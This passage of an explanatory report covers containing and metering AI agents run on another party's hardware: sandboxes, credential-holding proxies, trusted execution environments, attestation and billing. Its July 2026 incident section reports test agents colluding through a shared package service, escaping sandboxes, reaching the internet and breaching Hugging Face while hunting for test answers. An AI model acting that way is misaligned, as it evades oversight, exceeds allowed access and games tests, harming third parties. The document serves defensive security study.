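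A *proxy* is a program that makes connections on the workload's behalf. The host blocks every network path out of the sandbox except the one to the proxy, which checks each request against the allowlist before opening the real connection. A proxy that can read the request can apply finer rules than an address filter. For example, it could let the agent look up a reel in the catalogue but not change the entry.

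The proxy can also hold the workload's credentials. The agent sends its catalogue request without a password, and the proxy adds the password after approving the request. The agent never has the password, so it can't reveal it even if a planted caption tells it to. Unikraft, which sells microVMs, does this with a separate microVM that filters all outgoing traffic and holds the keys.

The proxy hides the password from the agent, but the agent can still use the account's permissions. If the catalogue account can delete entries, the agent can delete them through the proxy. The archive should therefore use a read-only account. An allowlist has a similar weakness, because if a permitted website accepts comments, the agent can post stolen data there.

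### OpenShell, a worked design

OpenShell, an open system from the chip company NVIDIA for running and governing agents, puts most of these controls together. *Airlock*, which builds on it, describes four main parts:

- The *gateway* is the only part that users deal with. Through it they create agents, set policies, provide credentials and exchange messages with a running agent.
- The *supervisor* decides which outgoing connections to allow, adds credentials and makes the connections. Each agent has its own supervisor.
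- The *broker* is a small program without special privileges that runs in the sandbox, starts the agent and intercepts its attempts to use the network.
- The *compute driver* puts the sandbox and supervisor in separate environments, such as two containers, and blocks every network path from the sandbox except the one to the supervisor.

Suppose the film agent needs the date of a reel from the catalogue. When the agent tries to open a connection, the broker uses seccomp to stop the system call and pass it to the supervisor. The supervisor finds the catalogue on the allowlist, adds the archive's password, opens the connection and relays the answer. It refuses connections to any other site. The broker also sets Landlock rules that limit which paths the agent can open files from.

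The broker shares the sandbox with the agent, so the agent might take over the broker. Even then, the agent's only network path would lead to the supervisor. This is how OpenShell tries to meet the condition that the monitor check every network access.

Whether the agent can tamper with the supervisor depends on what separates them. If they run in two containers, they share a kernel, so an agent that takes over the kernel can reach the supervisor, its policies and the passwords. *Airlock* moves the supervisor into a separate, hardware-protected virtual machine, but this cut network throughput by 51 to 70 per cent in a prototype. That would hardly matter for the film job, because catalogue entries are small.

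### The July 2026 incident

On 26 August OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its account of the July break-in at Hugging Face. That account and a longer technical report trace the events back to the spring.

OpenAI ran the agents it was testing in containers. Many of them had no internet access, but they could reach an internal service that supplied software packages. That service had internet access so that it could fetch the packages.

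On 12 May an agent that was missing a file left a note in the package service asking other agents for it. Others found such notes and added their own, and soon agents that should have worked alone were using the service as a message board. They could do this without breaking anything because OpenAI had given them a shared credential for the service. By 26 May some had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet.

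An internal team at OpenAI noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' traffic took the service down. OpenAI withdrew the shared credential from new jobs, blocked the weaknesses it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents were on the internet again the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed some of these warnings and failed to act on others.

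On 9 July two agents independently gained full control of the virtual machine around their test sandbox. One of them tried to connect to the internet, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it. The agent then got out through the package service. By 13 July, agents had run their own code on 41 of the workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets and copied four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and linked it to Hugging Face the following day.

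The agents looked for the answers to their hacking test at Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22 per cent), and these 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks mentioned on the message board during the incident. Impossible tasks seem to have kept the agents searching for a way around the rules. An ordinary job can also contain an impossible task. If the film archive gives the agent a list of 500 reels but can supply only 480, the archive should say so in the instructions, and the agent should be able to report the other 20 as missing.

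OpenAI has since changed its sandboxes in several ways:

- High-risk or untrusted model code must run in sandboxes based on virtual machines.
- Outgoing connections may go only to approved destinations. High-risk jobs get no internet access, direct or indirect, apart from a cached service for specific tasks.
- The sandbox and the surrounding cluster each enforce network limits independently.
- OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that agents can still reach.

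OpenAI has also extended its monitoring of the models' written reasoning. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI had tuned the monitor to recognise what these agents did.

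### Every allowed service belongs to the boundary

The setup broke the transitivity rule Lampson had stated 53 years earlier. The agents could call the package service, which was not confined, because it had internet access, and not trustworthy, because the agents could use it for their own purposes. The service also kept what one agent wrote where another could read it, which made it a storage channel. Stronger isolation around each container would not have stopped the notes or the connections through the service, because the agents could reach it without leaving their containers.

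The archive should therefore draw its boundary around everything the agent can contact. Before allowing a service, the archive needs to know what else the service can reach and whether the service stores anything another job can read. It should also assume the agent may gain control of the service. If the catalogue runs on the same server as the unreleased reels, a flaw in the catalogue could expose all of them, however well the sandbox works.

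The simplest solution is often to remove the agent's need for the service. The archive could install the agent's software before the job starts, copy the agreed reels into a read-only folder and export the catalogue entries to a file. The agent could then work without contacting the catalogue or a package service. If it needs a writable database, the archive can give it a private copy and delete the copy afterwards.

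An agent whose model runs elsewhere always needs access to that model. AWS's *Using Lambda MicroVMs as a sandbox for Claude Managed Agents* describes a microVM for Anthropic's self-hosted arrangement. The microVM can restrict what the tools reach, but their results still go to Anthropic, so the boundary around the customer's data includes Anthropic's systems.

DNS, the system that computers use to look up internet addresses, is easy to overlook, and many networks leave it open because ordinary programs stop working without it. Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, notes that OpenAI announced another pause in training in September after an agent reached an outside chatbot through DNS.

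### Whether sandboxing is enough

Researchers disagree about whether to rely on sandboxes, which is why Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, wrote about the question. The case for relying on them starts with the fact that OpenAI's mistakes were ordinary. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the agents had no need for access to a caching proxy. Green points out that when OpenAI rebuilt the package service in July, it left a weeks-old flaw in the Linux kernel unpatched. Staff had also seen several warnings and let testing continue. On this view, OpenAI built and ran its sandbox badly, and a better one would have contained the agents.

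Training a model to behave well and filtering out planted instructions reduce the number of attacks, but *Airlock* points out that neither offers a deterministic guarantee. A sandbox limits what the agent can do regardless of what it intends. If a machine has no network connection, even a highly capable agent cannot use it to send a message over the network.

One argument against relying on sandboxes is that agents can now look for flaws in them. *Airlock* cites escapes from virtual machines as well as containers, and the July agents found previously unknown flaws. Useful jobs also tend to need outside services. OpenAI says some of its tests needed web browsing or software packages, so they could not have run with everything disconnected. A sandbox that permits an action, such as saving a still, also permits it for any purpose.

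Sellers of microVMs are more confident. The subtitle of Unikraft's *The Mighty (micro)Virtual Machine* calls the microVM the only isolation primitive "that actually isolates". Vaughan-Nichols argues that AWS's new sandboxes deserve trust because the Nitro system beneath them has been in use since 2017. That record is some evidence of security, since intruders have had years to find a way through. It is weaker evidence that Nitro will withstand AI agents that can search for unknown flaws around the clock, and it doesn't cover the new code that manages the sandboxes.

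Several barriers are better than one only if they can fail separately. If two barriers each fail in one job in 100 and their failures are independent, both fail in one job in 10,000. If a single flaw in a shared kernel defeats both, they still fail in one job in 100. This is a good reason for OpenAI to enforce network limits both at the sandbox and in the surrounding cluster, and for OpenShell's users to avoid running the agent and its supervisor on the same kernel.

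Much of the disagreement arises because jobs differ in what they have to reach. The film job has its inputs copied in beforehand, its model on the same machine and no network connection, so a well-built sandbox can be almost enough to keep the agent away from everything else the archive owns, though it would not stop footage from leaving inside permitted files. For an agent that has to browse the web, the boundary includes too much software for anyone to verify, and the July incident is strong evidence that isolation needs other safeguards as well.

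Some of those other safeguards work well for the company that runs the model. When OpenAI repeated its hacking test with the instructions and surrounding software that its customers' agents normally have, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. The film archive cannot rewrite the group's secret prompts, retrain its model or read the model's reasoning without the group's consent, so it has to rely on its sandbox more than OpenAI does.

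## How the workload is protected from its host

The research group's weights have to reach the archive's machine in a form it can use, and the archive's staff run that machine. A sandbox limits what the agent can do, but it doesn't stop the archive from looking inside.

### The argument from control of the machine

Farmer and colleagues gave a separate reason for each goal they considered impossible. Together, these reasons make a single argument:

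1. A program is only data until a machine executes it, and it can act only through that machine.
2. The host controls the whole machine, so it can read or change anything in memory, alter any instruction before it runs, and stop the program at any time.
3. To use a secret, a program must at some moment have it in memory in readable form.
4. The host can therefore read every secret that the program uses.
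5. Any test that the program makes of its surroundings also runs on the host's machine, so the host can fake the result.
6. A visiting program can therefore neither keep a secret from its host nor be sure that the host is running it correctly.

Encrypting the model file does not solve this. If the agent carries the key, the archive can find it, or as Farmer and colleagues put it, "Someone will peek." Encrypting the key does not help either, because the archive's machine then needs a master key to unlock it, and the archive can find that too. The group could also send test jobs whose results it already knows, but an archive that interferes only in rare, important cases would usually pass.

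An agent can still encrypt its finished notes with the group's public key, because this requires no secret. This protects the notes from anyone who handles them later, but the archive could have read them while the agent was writing.

To protect a workload from its host, cryptographers have developed ways for a program to compute without its secrets in readable form, and chipmakers have designed hardware that limits the host's control of the machine.

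### Computing on encrypted data

In 1998 two cryptographers showed that a mobile agent could compute polynomial functions without revealing them to its host. The method uses *homomorphic encryption*, in which a calculation on encrypted numbers produces the encrypted answer.

Suppose the group scores each frame with the secret formula 3*x* + 5, where *x* is a number the archive holds, such as a count of people in the frame. The group encrypts the 3 and the 5 with a scheme in which multiplying two encrypted numbers gives the encryption of their sum, so that E(*a*) × E(*b*) = E(*a* + *b*). If *x* is 4, the archive multiplies four copies of E(3) together to get E(12), then multiplies by E(5) to get E(17). The group decrypts this to get 17, and the archive never sees the 3, the 5 or the 17.

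Polynomials this simple cannot run an AI model. *Fully homomorphic encryption*, which cryptographers first achieved in 2009, allows any number of additions and multiplications, so in principle it can run a language model, but it is very slow. Systems published by 2025 needed from about half a minute to several minutes on GPUs to process 128 tokens with BERT-base, a small language model from 2018 with about 110 million parameters. Without encryption, a GPU does this in milliseconds. If encryption slowed the film agent only a thousandfold, its two GPU-hours would become 2,000, or about 83 days.

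Even if it added no overhead, the method would suit the film job badly. The agent picks its next frame based on what it has just seen, but the archive's computer cannot act on a choice it cannot read. The computer would have to process every frame or have the group decrypt each choice.

The archive also could not review the results. In the example, the group can work backwards from 17 to learn that *x* was 4, and the archive would have released that fact inside a number it could not read. The encryption also does not prove that the archive did the right calculation, since the archive could have applied a different formula to the encrypted numbers. Homomorphic encryption therefore refutes the claim that secrecy is impossible, but not the claim about correct execution.

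### Hardware that its owner does not fully control

A TEE depends on a part of the processor that operates by its manufacturer's rules even when the machine's owner wants something else. In 1998, *On the Problem of Trust in Mobile Agent Systems* proposed using trusted hardware at the host to protect visiting agents. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), introduced in 2015, brought the idea to ordinary processors.

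In *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer*, Michaud, Ramezanian and colleagues (2025) distinguish TEEs that protect one process, as SGX does, from those that protect a whole virtual machine. Protecting one process keeps the trusted computing base small, but developers usually have to adapt their programs. The second kind, a *confidential virtual machine*, can run an operating system and existing software, so the group could put its agent in one with few changes.

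The processor encrypts the virtual machine's data on its way to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back, with a key that the hypervisor and the host's operating system never have. An administrator who copies the memory gets only encrypted data. To stop the host from moving or overwriting that data, the processor also enforces rules about who may use each block of memory.

But the group is in another building and cannot see whether the archive is using such a processor or a software imitation. It needs *attestation*, a hardware-signed statement identifying the software that the TEE loaded. The statement contains a *measurement*, a hash of that software.

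For the group's model, the procedure could go as follows:

1. *Preparation.* The group builds a virtual machine image that contains the agent's code but not its weights or prompts. It encrypts the weights and prompts with a key that it keeps, works out what measurement the image should produce, and sends the image and the encrypted files to the archive.
2. *Measurement.* The archive starts the image as a confidential virtual machine. The processor's trusted firmware hashes the image as it loads. If a technician has added a line that saves a copy of the weights, the measurement changes.
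3. *Challenge.* The group sends a random number that it has never used before. Without this, the archive could send back an old report from an honest start and then run something else.
4. *Report.* Software inside the virtual machine creates a new pair of keys, one public and one private, and obtains a signed report from the GPU. The processor then signs a statement that covers the measurement, the random number, the public key and the GPU's report.
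5. *Comparison.* The group checks that the signatures lead back to the chipmakers, that the random number is its own, that the firmware is recent and that debugging is off. It then compares the measurement with the value it expected.
6. *Release.* If everything matches, the group encrypts the model's key with the public key from the report and sends it. Only the virtual machine has the private key that unlocks it. If anything differs, the group sends nothing and the archive is left with files it cannot open.

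The film job has no network connection, so the archive has to relay these messages before it gives the agent any footage. Relaying them does not expose the group's secrets, because the archive cannot unlock the key and cannot alter the report without breaking a signature.

*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a working system of this kind. The system places NVIDIA's report inside Intel's signed statement, so that one proof covers both chips, and binds the released key to the virtual machine that requested it.

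The group also has to protect the checker, the program that does the comparing, because the archive supplies its input. Each platform has its own report format, and a flaw in the code that reads one of them could let a malicious report take over the checker. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) runs that code inside a WebAssembly sandbox. For AMD's reports, this added less than 3 milliseconds when the checker could use fast built-in cryptography.

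A confidential virtual machine hides the agent from the archive's monitor as well as from its technicians. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* points out that such machines don't by themselves supervise an agent's actions. The archive can still control the disks and network from outside. It can also ask for a sandbox inside the TEE. The archive can inspect the sandbox's code beforehand, and the measurement confirms that the sandbox is present.

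*A Comprehensive Trusted Runtime for WebAssembly with Intel SGX* (Ménétrey, Pasin and colleagues, 2023) describes a two-way sandbox, which protects the host and the program from each other, built by running WebAssembly programs inside SGX, a trusted execution environment (TEE). Credora, a credit-scoring company, used it in production at 0.7 to 1.17 times the speed of its original software. A monitor can run inside a TEE in the same way.

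### The main platforms

The film job's model runs on a GPU, which the CPU's TEE does not cover. The group therefore needs protection on both chips and on the connection between them.

| Platform | What it protects | How it keeps the host out | Whom the origin relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel TDX | A virtual machine | Intel's firmware controls how the virtual machine's memory is laid out | Intel |
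| AMD SEV-SNP | A virtual machine | A table records who owns each block of memory, and a security processor on the chip sets it up | AMD |
| Arm CCA | A virtual machine, which Arm calls a realm | A small firmware monitor separates realms from the hypervisor | Arm and the company that made the chip |
| NVIDIA confidential GPUs | The model and data on the GPU | The GPU starts in a protected mode and encrypts its traffic with the processor | NVIDIA and the processor's maker |

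A confidential virtual machine should check that its GPU is genuine, because the host could otherwise attach an ordinary GPU and read the weights from its memory. In *PAL\*M* (2026), which uses Intel TDX with an NVIDIA H100, the virtual machine must first obtain a signed token from the GPU showing the GPU's configuration.

### What protection costs in speed

Protected inference (running a trained model) is slower than ordinary inference, but not by anything like the factor that homomorphic encryption imposes. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested two language models on one GPU at fixed rates of requests. With protection on, users waited 22 per cent longer for the first token from Mistral-7B and 28 per cent longer from the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B. Total output per second fell by 15.0 and 17.5 per cent. (The benchmark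 gives these gaps as 17.7 and 21.1 per cent because it divides by the slower, protected rate.)

If the film agent slowed down as much, it would take two hours to do the work an unprotected agent does in 99 to 102 minutes. The delay before the first token would matter less, because nobody is waiting for the agent to reply.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a performance loss of 1 to 3 per cent on NVIDIA's newer B200 GPUs with Intel TDX after tuning the software. With standard software, the loss was 30 to 40 per cent in some set-ups. Training on eight GPUs had a loss of 10 to 13 per cent.

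Most of the avoidable loss of speed came from sending instructions to the GPU, whose calculations ran at almost full speed. Each instruction to start a piece of work took about 12 microseconds longer because it had to pass through an encrypted channel. In a synthetic test with about 181 such instructions per step, protection made each step take 2.41 times as long. When the software recorded the whole step once and submitted it as a unit, the ratio fell to 1.04.

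Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential computing vendor, which benefits from low overhead figures, but their explanation of the overhead is specific enough for others to test. The two benchmarks also used different GPUs, models and software, so the newer hardware may account for little of the difference. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* reports that performance on AMD's SEV-SNP with an H100 matched that of unprotected deployments, although a confidential virtual machine took about 18 seconds to start. The film agent feeds images to its model, so the group should time a trial run before it agrees to a two-hour limit.

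### What attestation does not show

The group can use a matching measurement to confirm that the archive loaded the expected software, but not that the software is free of flaws. Michaud and colleagues note that a TEE cannot protect its data if an attacker can exploit the code inside. For example, an attacker could use a specially made reel to exploit a bug in the agent's video reader, take over the agent and copy the weights into the output folder.

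Like the group's signature on its code, the measurement shows only that nobody has altered the agent. An unaltered agent could still behave badly, so the archive has to confine it.

Attestation usually does not establish where the machine is. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes that NVIDIA's signed evidence identifies the GPU and its firmware but not where the GPU is. The platform in *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* ties each virtual machine to its provider's internet address and makes it permanently inaccessible if the address changes. This can interrupt honest providers, and an internet address is only weak evidence of location.

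The group may check one machine and then send its secrets to another. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying attestation evidence to a connection secured with ordinary web encryption. None prevented an attacker from diverting the client to a compromised machine. The weakness affected Meta's private AI processing for WhatsApp, among other systems.

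Finally, even after a perfect report, the archive can switch off the machine before the job finishes, but it would learn nothing about the model by doing so.

### Attacks through the host's software

The makers of TEEs promise protection even from a host that controls the operating system and the hypervisor, so a successful attack by such a host defeats the protection they promise. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes two such attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP, both published in November. Skyfall let a host read data from a protected virtual machine. Mior let a host read and change a protected virtual machine's memory, and make a malicious virtual machine's report describe harmless software. Mior also required control of the server's start-up firmware, which a host that owns the server already has.

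AMD lists fixes for both attacks dated 12 August, but server owners receive them through the server manufacturers. AMD planned to supply the manufacturers with the firmware in November for Skyfall and in December for Mior. The archive then has to install it, and an archive that wanted the group's model would have a reason not to. The group should therefore set a minimum firmware version and withhold its key from any server running an older one.

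Even that check can fail. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) used only software to extract the secret from which AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP chips derives its signing keys. A host with that secret could sign a report that lists newer firmware than the chip is running, so the group would have to exclude that whole generation.

Research has shown that a malicious host can also infer private data from the pattern and timing of a virtual machine's memory use. Intel responded in *TDXRay* (2026) that software inside the TEE can prevent this by following Intel's guidance, so the group is responsible for writing the agent that way.

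### Attacks by someone who can open the machine

Four attacks published in 2025 and 2026 require physical access to the server:

- WireTap (2025) extracted secrets from Intel's SGX on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory.
- Battering RAM (2025), according to KU Leuven, extracted sensitive data from protected cloud servers with a module that cost less than €50.
- TEE.fail (2025), which Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, describe, defeated Intel and AMD protections on servers with newer DDR5 memory, and the NVIDIA attestation that relies on them, for under $1,000.
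- DDRop (2026), which De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, built from $159 of parts, interfered with protected virtual machines on Intel and AMD servers and forged Intel attestation.

Intel and AMD do not count such physical attacks as failures of their products. Intel said in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the new research did not change its view that these attacks were out of scope. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations for the same reason. The DDRop researchers informed both companies before publishing.

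*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces the TEE.fail and Battering RAM attacks to memory encryption that always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext. It says that fixing this weakness requires changes to the processor, so a software update would not be enough.

Intel accepted weaker protection in SGX so that it could protect more memory. Ménétrey and colleagues explain that the early version kept hashes of all its protected memory to detect tampering, but could protect at most 256 MiB. A model of several gigabytes would not have fitted. The server version can protect up to 512 GiB, but has fewer defences against hardware attacks.

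Intel and AMD assume that a trustworthy operator guards the building. That assumption is often reasonable when the host is a large cloud company. Its data centres have guards and access records, and a technician who wants one customer's model has to find the right server and tamper with it unnoticed. According to *TEE Anchor*, machines in tightly guarded data centres should resist physical attacks better.

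The film archive, however, owns the server, and the group wants protection from the archive itself. The archive's guards would let its own technician in. If the model is worth $5,000 to the archive, as in the earlier example, $159 of parts is not much of a deterrent, although the skilled labour would cost far more.

The TEE still forces a dishonest archive to plan an attack and modify the server. That would be much harder to explain in court than a simple copy of the weights, which a curious employee might pass off as a routine backup if there were no TEE. But this helps the group only if it discovers the attack, and a forged report would look normal.

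Chuang and colleagues suggest that users verify a machine's location, or release secrets only to particular processors they know are in secure places. For the film job, the archive could rent a confidential GPU machine from a cloud company that both sides accept, and the group could approve its processor by identity. Neither side would then have easy physical access to the machine. But the footage would have to leave the archive's building, and both sides would rely on the same hardware, the archive to protect its footage and the group to protect its model. If the archive refuses, the group can send a less valuable model that it could accept losing.

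## Metering what the workload uses

The archive needs to measure what the agent uses so that it can stop the agent at two hours and 300 MB, and it may also want to charge the group for the machine. The archive can rely on its own counter for the limits because they protect only the archive, but if it bills the group, the group has to be able to trust the count too.

### Limits

On Linux, a host can set many of its limits with *control groups*, a kernel feature that restricts the total resources a set of programs can use. Disk quotas, network rules and GPU partitions cover most of the rest. The group delegating the work needs to know what happens at each limit, because some limits slow the agent down and others end the job.

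| Limit | Possible setting for the film job | What happens when the agent reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Processor time | 800 ms in every 100 ms, which equals eight cores | The agent waits for the next 100 ms, so it slows down |
| Memory | 64 GB | The kernel tries to free some memory, then kills a program in the unit |
| Number of processes | 500 | The agent cannot start another process, but the existing ones continue |
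| Disk quota | 300 MB of output | The write fails, and the agent can delete something and try again |
| Network quota | None allowed | The kernel blocks the traffic |
| GPU partition | One GPU, or a fixed part of one | Requests for more memory fail, which crashes many programs, while heavy computation takes longer |
| Deadline | Two hours by the archive's clock | The archive tells the agent to stop, waits briefly, then kills it |

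The processor limit caps the agent's speed but not its total processor time, so the archive also needs the deadline to keep the agent's use of eight cores within 16 core-hours. The memory limit is the most dangerous for the group because the kernel can kill the agent without warning, so the agent should save its notes as it works.

These limits still work when the agent runs in a TEE, because the archive supplies the processor time, memory and disk space and can withhold any of them.

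### Two logs that disagree

Suppose the archive charges $3 for each hour of GPU time. The archive's clock measured 118 minutes for the job, but the group's log, which adds up the time the agent was running, recorded 74, because the archive paused the job for 44 minutes while its staff dealt with a full disk. The archive wants $5.90 and the group offers $3.70.

Both logs may be accurate. The archive kept the GPU reserved during the pause and could not rent it to anyone else, but the group got no work out of it. The deadline kept running, so the agent finished with only two minutes to spare. A contract can settle who pays for a pause and whether the deadline stops during one, but not how long the pause lasted.

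Neither log is good evidence of that. The archive's staff can edit the archive's log, and the group wrote the program that produced the agent's log. The group can't fully rely on its own log either, because the agent had to get the time from the archive's operating system.

Hosts can also bill customers wrongly by accident. Tople, Park and colleagues (2018), in *VERICOUNT*, cite research that found bugs at two cloud companies. Amazon's gave customers free processor time, and Rackspace's overcharged them for storage. Tople and colleagues consider control groups a poor basis for bills, because the customer would have to trust the host's whole operating system.

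Putting the agent in a TEE does not settle the dispute because, as Goltzsche and colleagues point out, the customer has no reason to trust a count made outside the TEE and the host cannot see a count made inside it.

Elapsed time is also a poor unit inside a TEE. With Intel's SGX, a program has to get the time through the host's operating system, which can delay the response. The host can also interrupt the program at any moment and resume it later, and the processor hides the interruption from the program. Some newer confidential virtual machines have a clock that the host cannot alter, but it keeps running during a pause. And an old processor does less work in an hour than a new one.

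### Timing the work from inside

VeriCount, built by Tople and colleagues, puts the meter and the program in the same *enclave*, Intel's term for an area of memory that SGX protects. The meter reads SGX's trusted clock whenever the program enters or leaves the enclave, which separates the program's own computing time from the time it spends waiting for the operating system. Before the job, the two sides agree on prices, how many times the host may restart a crashed program, and how long the operating system may take to answer a request.

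A host can also inflate a bill without tampering with the meter, by starting a second copy of the program, feeding the program the same input twice, or repeatedly restarting it. VeriCount gives each copy a hardware counter whose identity only the enclave and the customer know, and each restart increases the counter. Each input must carry a secret random number, which the customer increases by one to send the same input again.

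The customer might cheat too, by writing a program that changes the meter's figures. VeriCount therefore sandboxes the program inside the enclave, and the host checks before launch that the program still contains every call to the meter. On average, programs ran 3.62 per cent slower than in an enclave without the meter.

VeriCount's weakness is its clock, which counts in whole seconds and so recorded no computing time for a test program that had used 0.91 seconds. More seriously, as *S-FaaS* (Alder, Asokan and colleagues, 2018) notes, VeriCount counts a pause as computing time if the host interrupts the enclave while the program is computing. The agreed response time does not help, because it covers only requests that the program makes. In the film job, the group would pay for all 44 minutes.

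S-FaaS, a system for running customers' short programs, measures each program's running time with a timer that stops when the host interrupts the work. One thread runs the program while another thread on the same processor core counts ticks, each lasting a fixed number of processor cycles.

The processor runs each tick as a *transaction*, a block of instructions whose results it discards if certain memory changes before the block ends. In S-FaaS, that memory includes the area where the processor saves the program's state during an interruption. An interruption therefore cancels the current tick, and counting resumes only when the program does.

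The host could interrupt the timer thread instead, but that would only reduce the amount it can charge. The count is therefore a lower bound, and the group would pay for 74 minutes or slightly less. The enclave signs the final figures for time, memory and network traffic, so either side can show them to a third party. It can also include a tag produced by the program, such as a fingerprint of the client's access key, which lets the customer reject charges for runs that nobody requested.

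S-FaaS slowed five test programs by 5.3 per cent on average, or 6.3 per cent with encryption and a signed receipt. Goltzsche and colleagues object that its timer uses as many processor cycles as the program and that the method requires single-threaded programs. Alder and colleagues had partly answered the first objection by noting that some cloud companies already leave the second thread of each core unused. But the film agent needs eight cores, so the single-thread requirement would prevent it from using S-FaaS as designed.

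### Counting instructions instead of minutes

AccTEE, which Goltzsche and colleagues published a year later, avoids the clock by counting the instructions that a program executes. It runs programs in WebAssembly inside SGX, and this two-way sandbox also protects the counter from both sides. A job goes through four steps:

1. The customer compiles its program to WebAssembly.
2. One enclave adds counting instructions to the program and issues evidence, such as a signed statement, that it has done so.
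3. A second enclave, on the host's machine, checks this evidence and runs the program.
4. The second enclave produces a log of the processor, memory and data use, either at intervals or on request.

The code of both enclaves is public, so each side can inspect it and use attestation to confirm that the host is running it. This is why both can accept the log. To use the log as evidence in a later dispute, they would also want the enclave to sign it, as S-FaaS does. (The prototype did not put the second step in an enclave, so it did not test the whole design.)

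AccTEE divides the program into *basic blocks*, which are runs of instructions that always execute from first to last. It adds each block's total to a counter at the end of the block, because adding one after every instruction would be slow. It then combines these additions where it can.

Suppose a program runs block A (3 instructions), then either B (2) or C (5), and then D (4). The route through B takes 3 + 2 + 4 = 9 instructions, and the route through C takes 3 + 5 + 4 = 12. AccTEE can add 9 in block D and another 3 in block C, which gives the right total on both routes with two additions instead of four. For many loops, it calculates the number of repetitions and adds the loop's total instruction count once at the end.

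The program cannot change the counter, because AccTEE stores it in a variable that the original code never mentions, and WebAssembly code must specify which of these variables it will use before it runs.

Instructions also differ in how long they take to run. Goltzsche and colleagues timed 127 of them and found that 74 per cent took fewer than 10 processor cycles, while a few, such as some divisions and square roots, took more than 50. AccTEE gives each instruction a *weight* based on these timings, so a division adds more to the bill than an addition.

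For memory, AccTEE can charge for the largest amount the program used, or for the amount in use over the course of the job, measuring time by the instruction count. Input and output are simpler to meter because the software that runs the WebAssembly program handles all its data transfers and can count the bytes.

The accounting slowed programs by at most 10 per cent in three scenarios: volunteer computing, short cloud functions, and websites whose visitors run computations instead of paying money. An image classifier, the closest of these programs to the film agent, ran 34 per cent slower with a simple counter but only 4 per cent slower inside SGX after AccTEE combined the additions to the counter.

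These figures exclude the slowdown from WebAssembly and SGX. On average across 29 test programs, running WebAssembly inside SGX took 2.1 times as long as running the program directly. Much of the worst slowdown came from programs that needed more than the 93 MB of protected memory then available.

Under AccTEE, the archive's pause would not change the bill. The group could also check the count by running a sample job itself, because a program that makes no random choices executes the same number of instructions on any machine when given the same input.

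However, the count can differ a lot from the host's real costs. Reading memory in random order took up to 1,700 times as many cycles as reading it in sequence, and AccTEE cannot predict which order a program will use. A customer could therefore write a program that has a low count but is expensive for the host to run. AccTEE also leaves out most work done outside the WebAssembly program, so it would miss the film agent's largest cost, running the model on the GPU.

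### GPU time

Nobody has yet built an equivalent of AccTEE's counter into a GPU. NVIDIA's confidential mode hides the model and its data from the host, but it does not guarantee an account of the resources used, according to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026). The paper studies timing and memory measurements that could help fill the gap, but treats them as indicators of use, not proof.

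GPU figures usually come from NVIDIA's monitoring interface, which reports how busy a chip is and how much memory programs are using. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) warns that these reports can be forged or replayed. It also distinguishes the capacity a GPU has on paper from the computing it delivers. A chip that slows down because it is too hot delivers less computing, but the customer still pays for the full hour.

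The customer may not know which chip it is paying for. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* describes a check for customers who rent GPUs without attestation. The customer runs small programs on the rented GPU and uses their timing as a fingerprint of the chip. This could reveal that the customer was given a cheaper chip or moved to another one, but it does not measure how much work the chip did for the customer. So even if the archive and the group agreed on 74 minutes, they might disagree about how much computing each minute provided.

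### Tokens

Counting tokens avoids some of these problems, because the number of tokens a model reads and writes does not depend on the GPU's speed or on how long the archive pauses the model. However, the provider of a commercial AI service counts the tokens itself.

The provider can overstate the count by claiming that the model divided the text more finely. In an example from Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, a model produces the word "Damascus" as two tokens and the provider reports four. They describe the provider's gain as

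profit = price of the reported tokens − cost of generating the real tokens − cost of the deception.

If the model produces a word as two tokens and the provider reports four, the provider's income from the word doubles while the cost of generating it stays the same. The customer receives the same word either way and cannot prove that the model produced it as two tokens.

Artola Velasco and colleagues considered making providers reveal how likely the model was to choose each token, so that customers could challenge an implausible division of the text into tokens. Finding the plausible-looking division with the most tokens is computationally hard, but their quick method found ones with enough tokens to make cheating profitable.

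They also proved that, when a price is the sum of separate prices for each token, only prices proportional to the number of characters remove the incentive. "Damascus" has eight characters however the provider divides it into tokens. The drawback is that profit then varies from token to token, although the provider can set the price to keep its average profit margin the same.

A price per character would not help with hidden reasoning. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) quotes documents in which OpenAI and Google say they charge for it, and gives an example of a single request that used 2,624 reasoning tokens.

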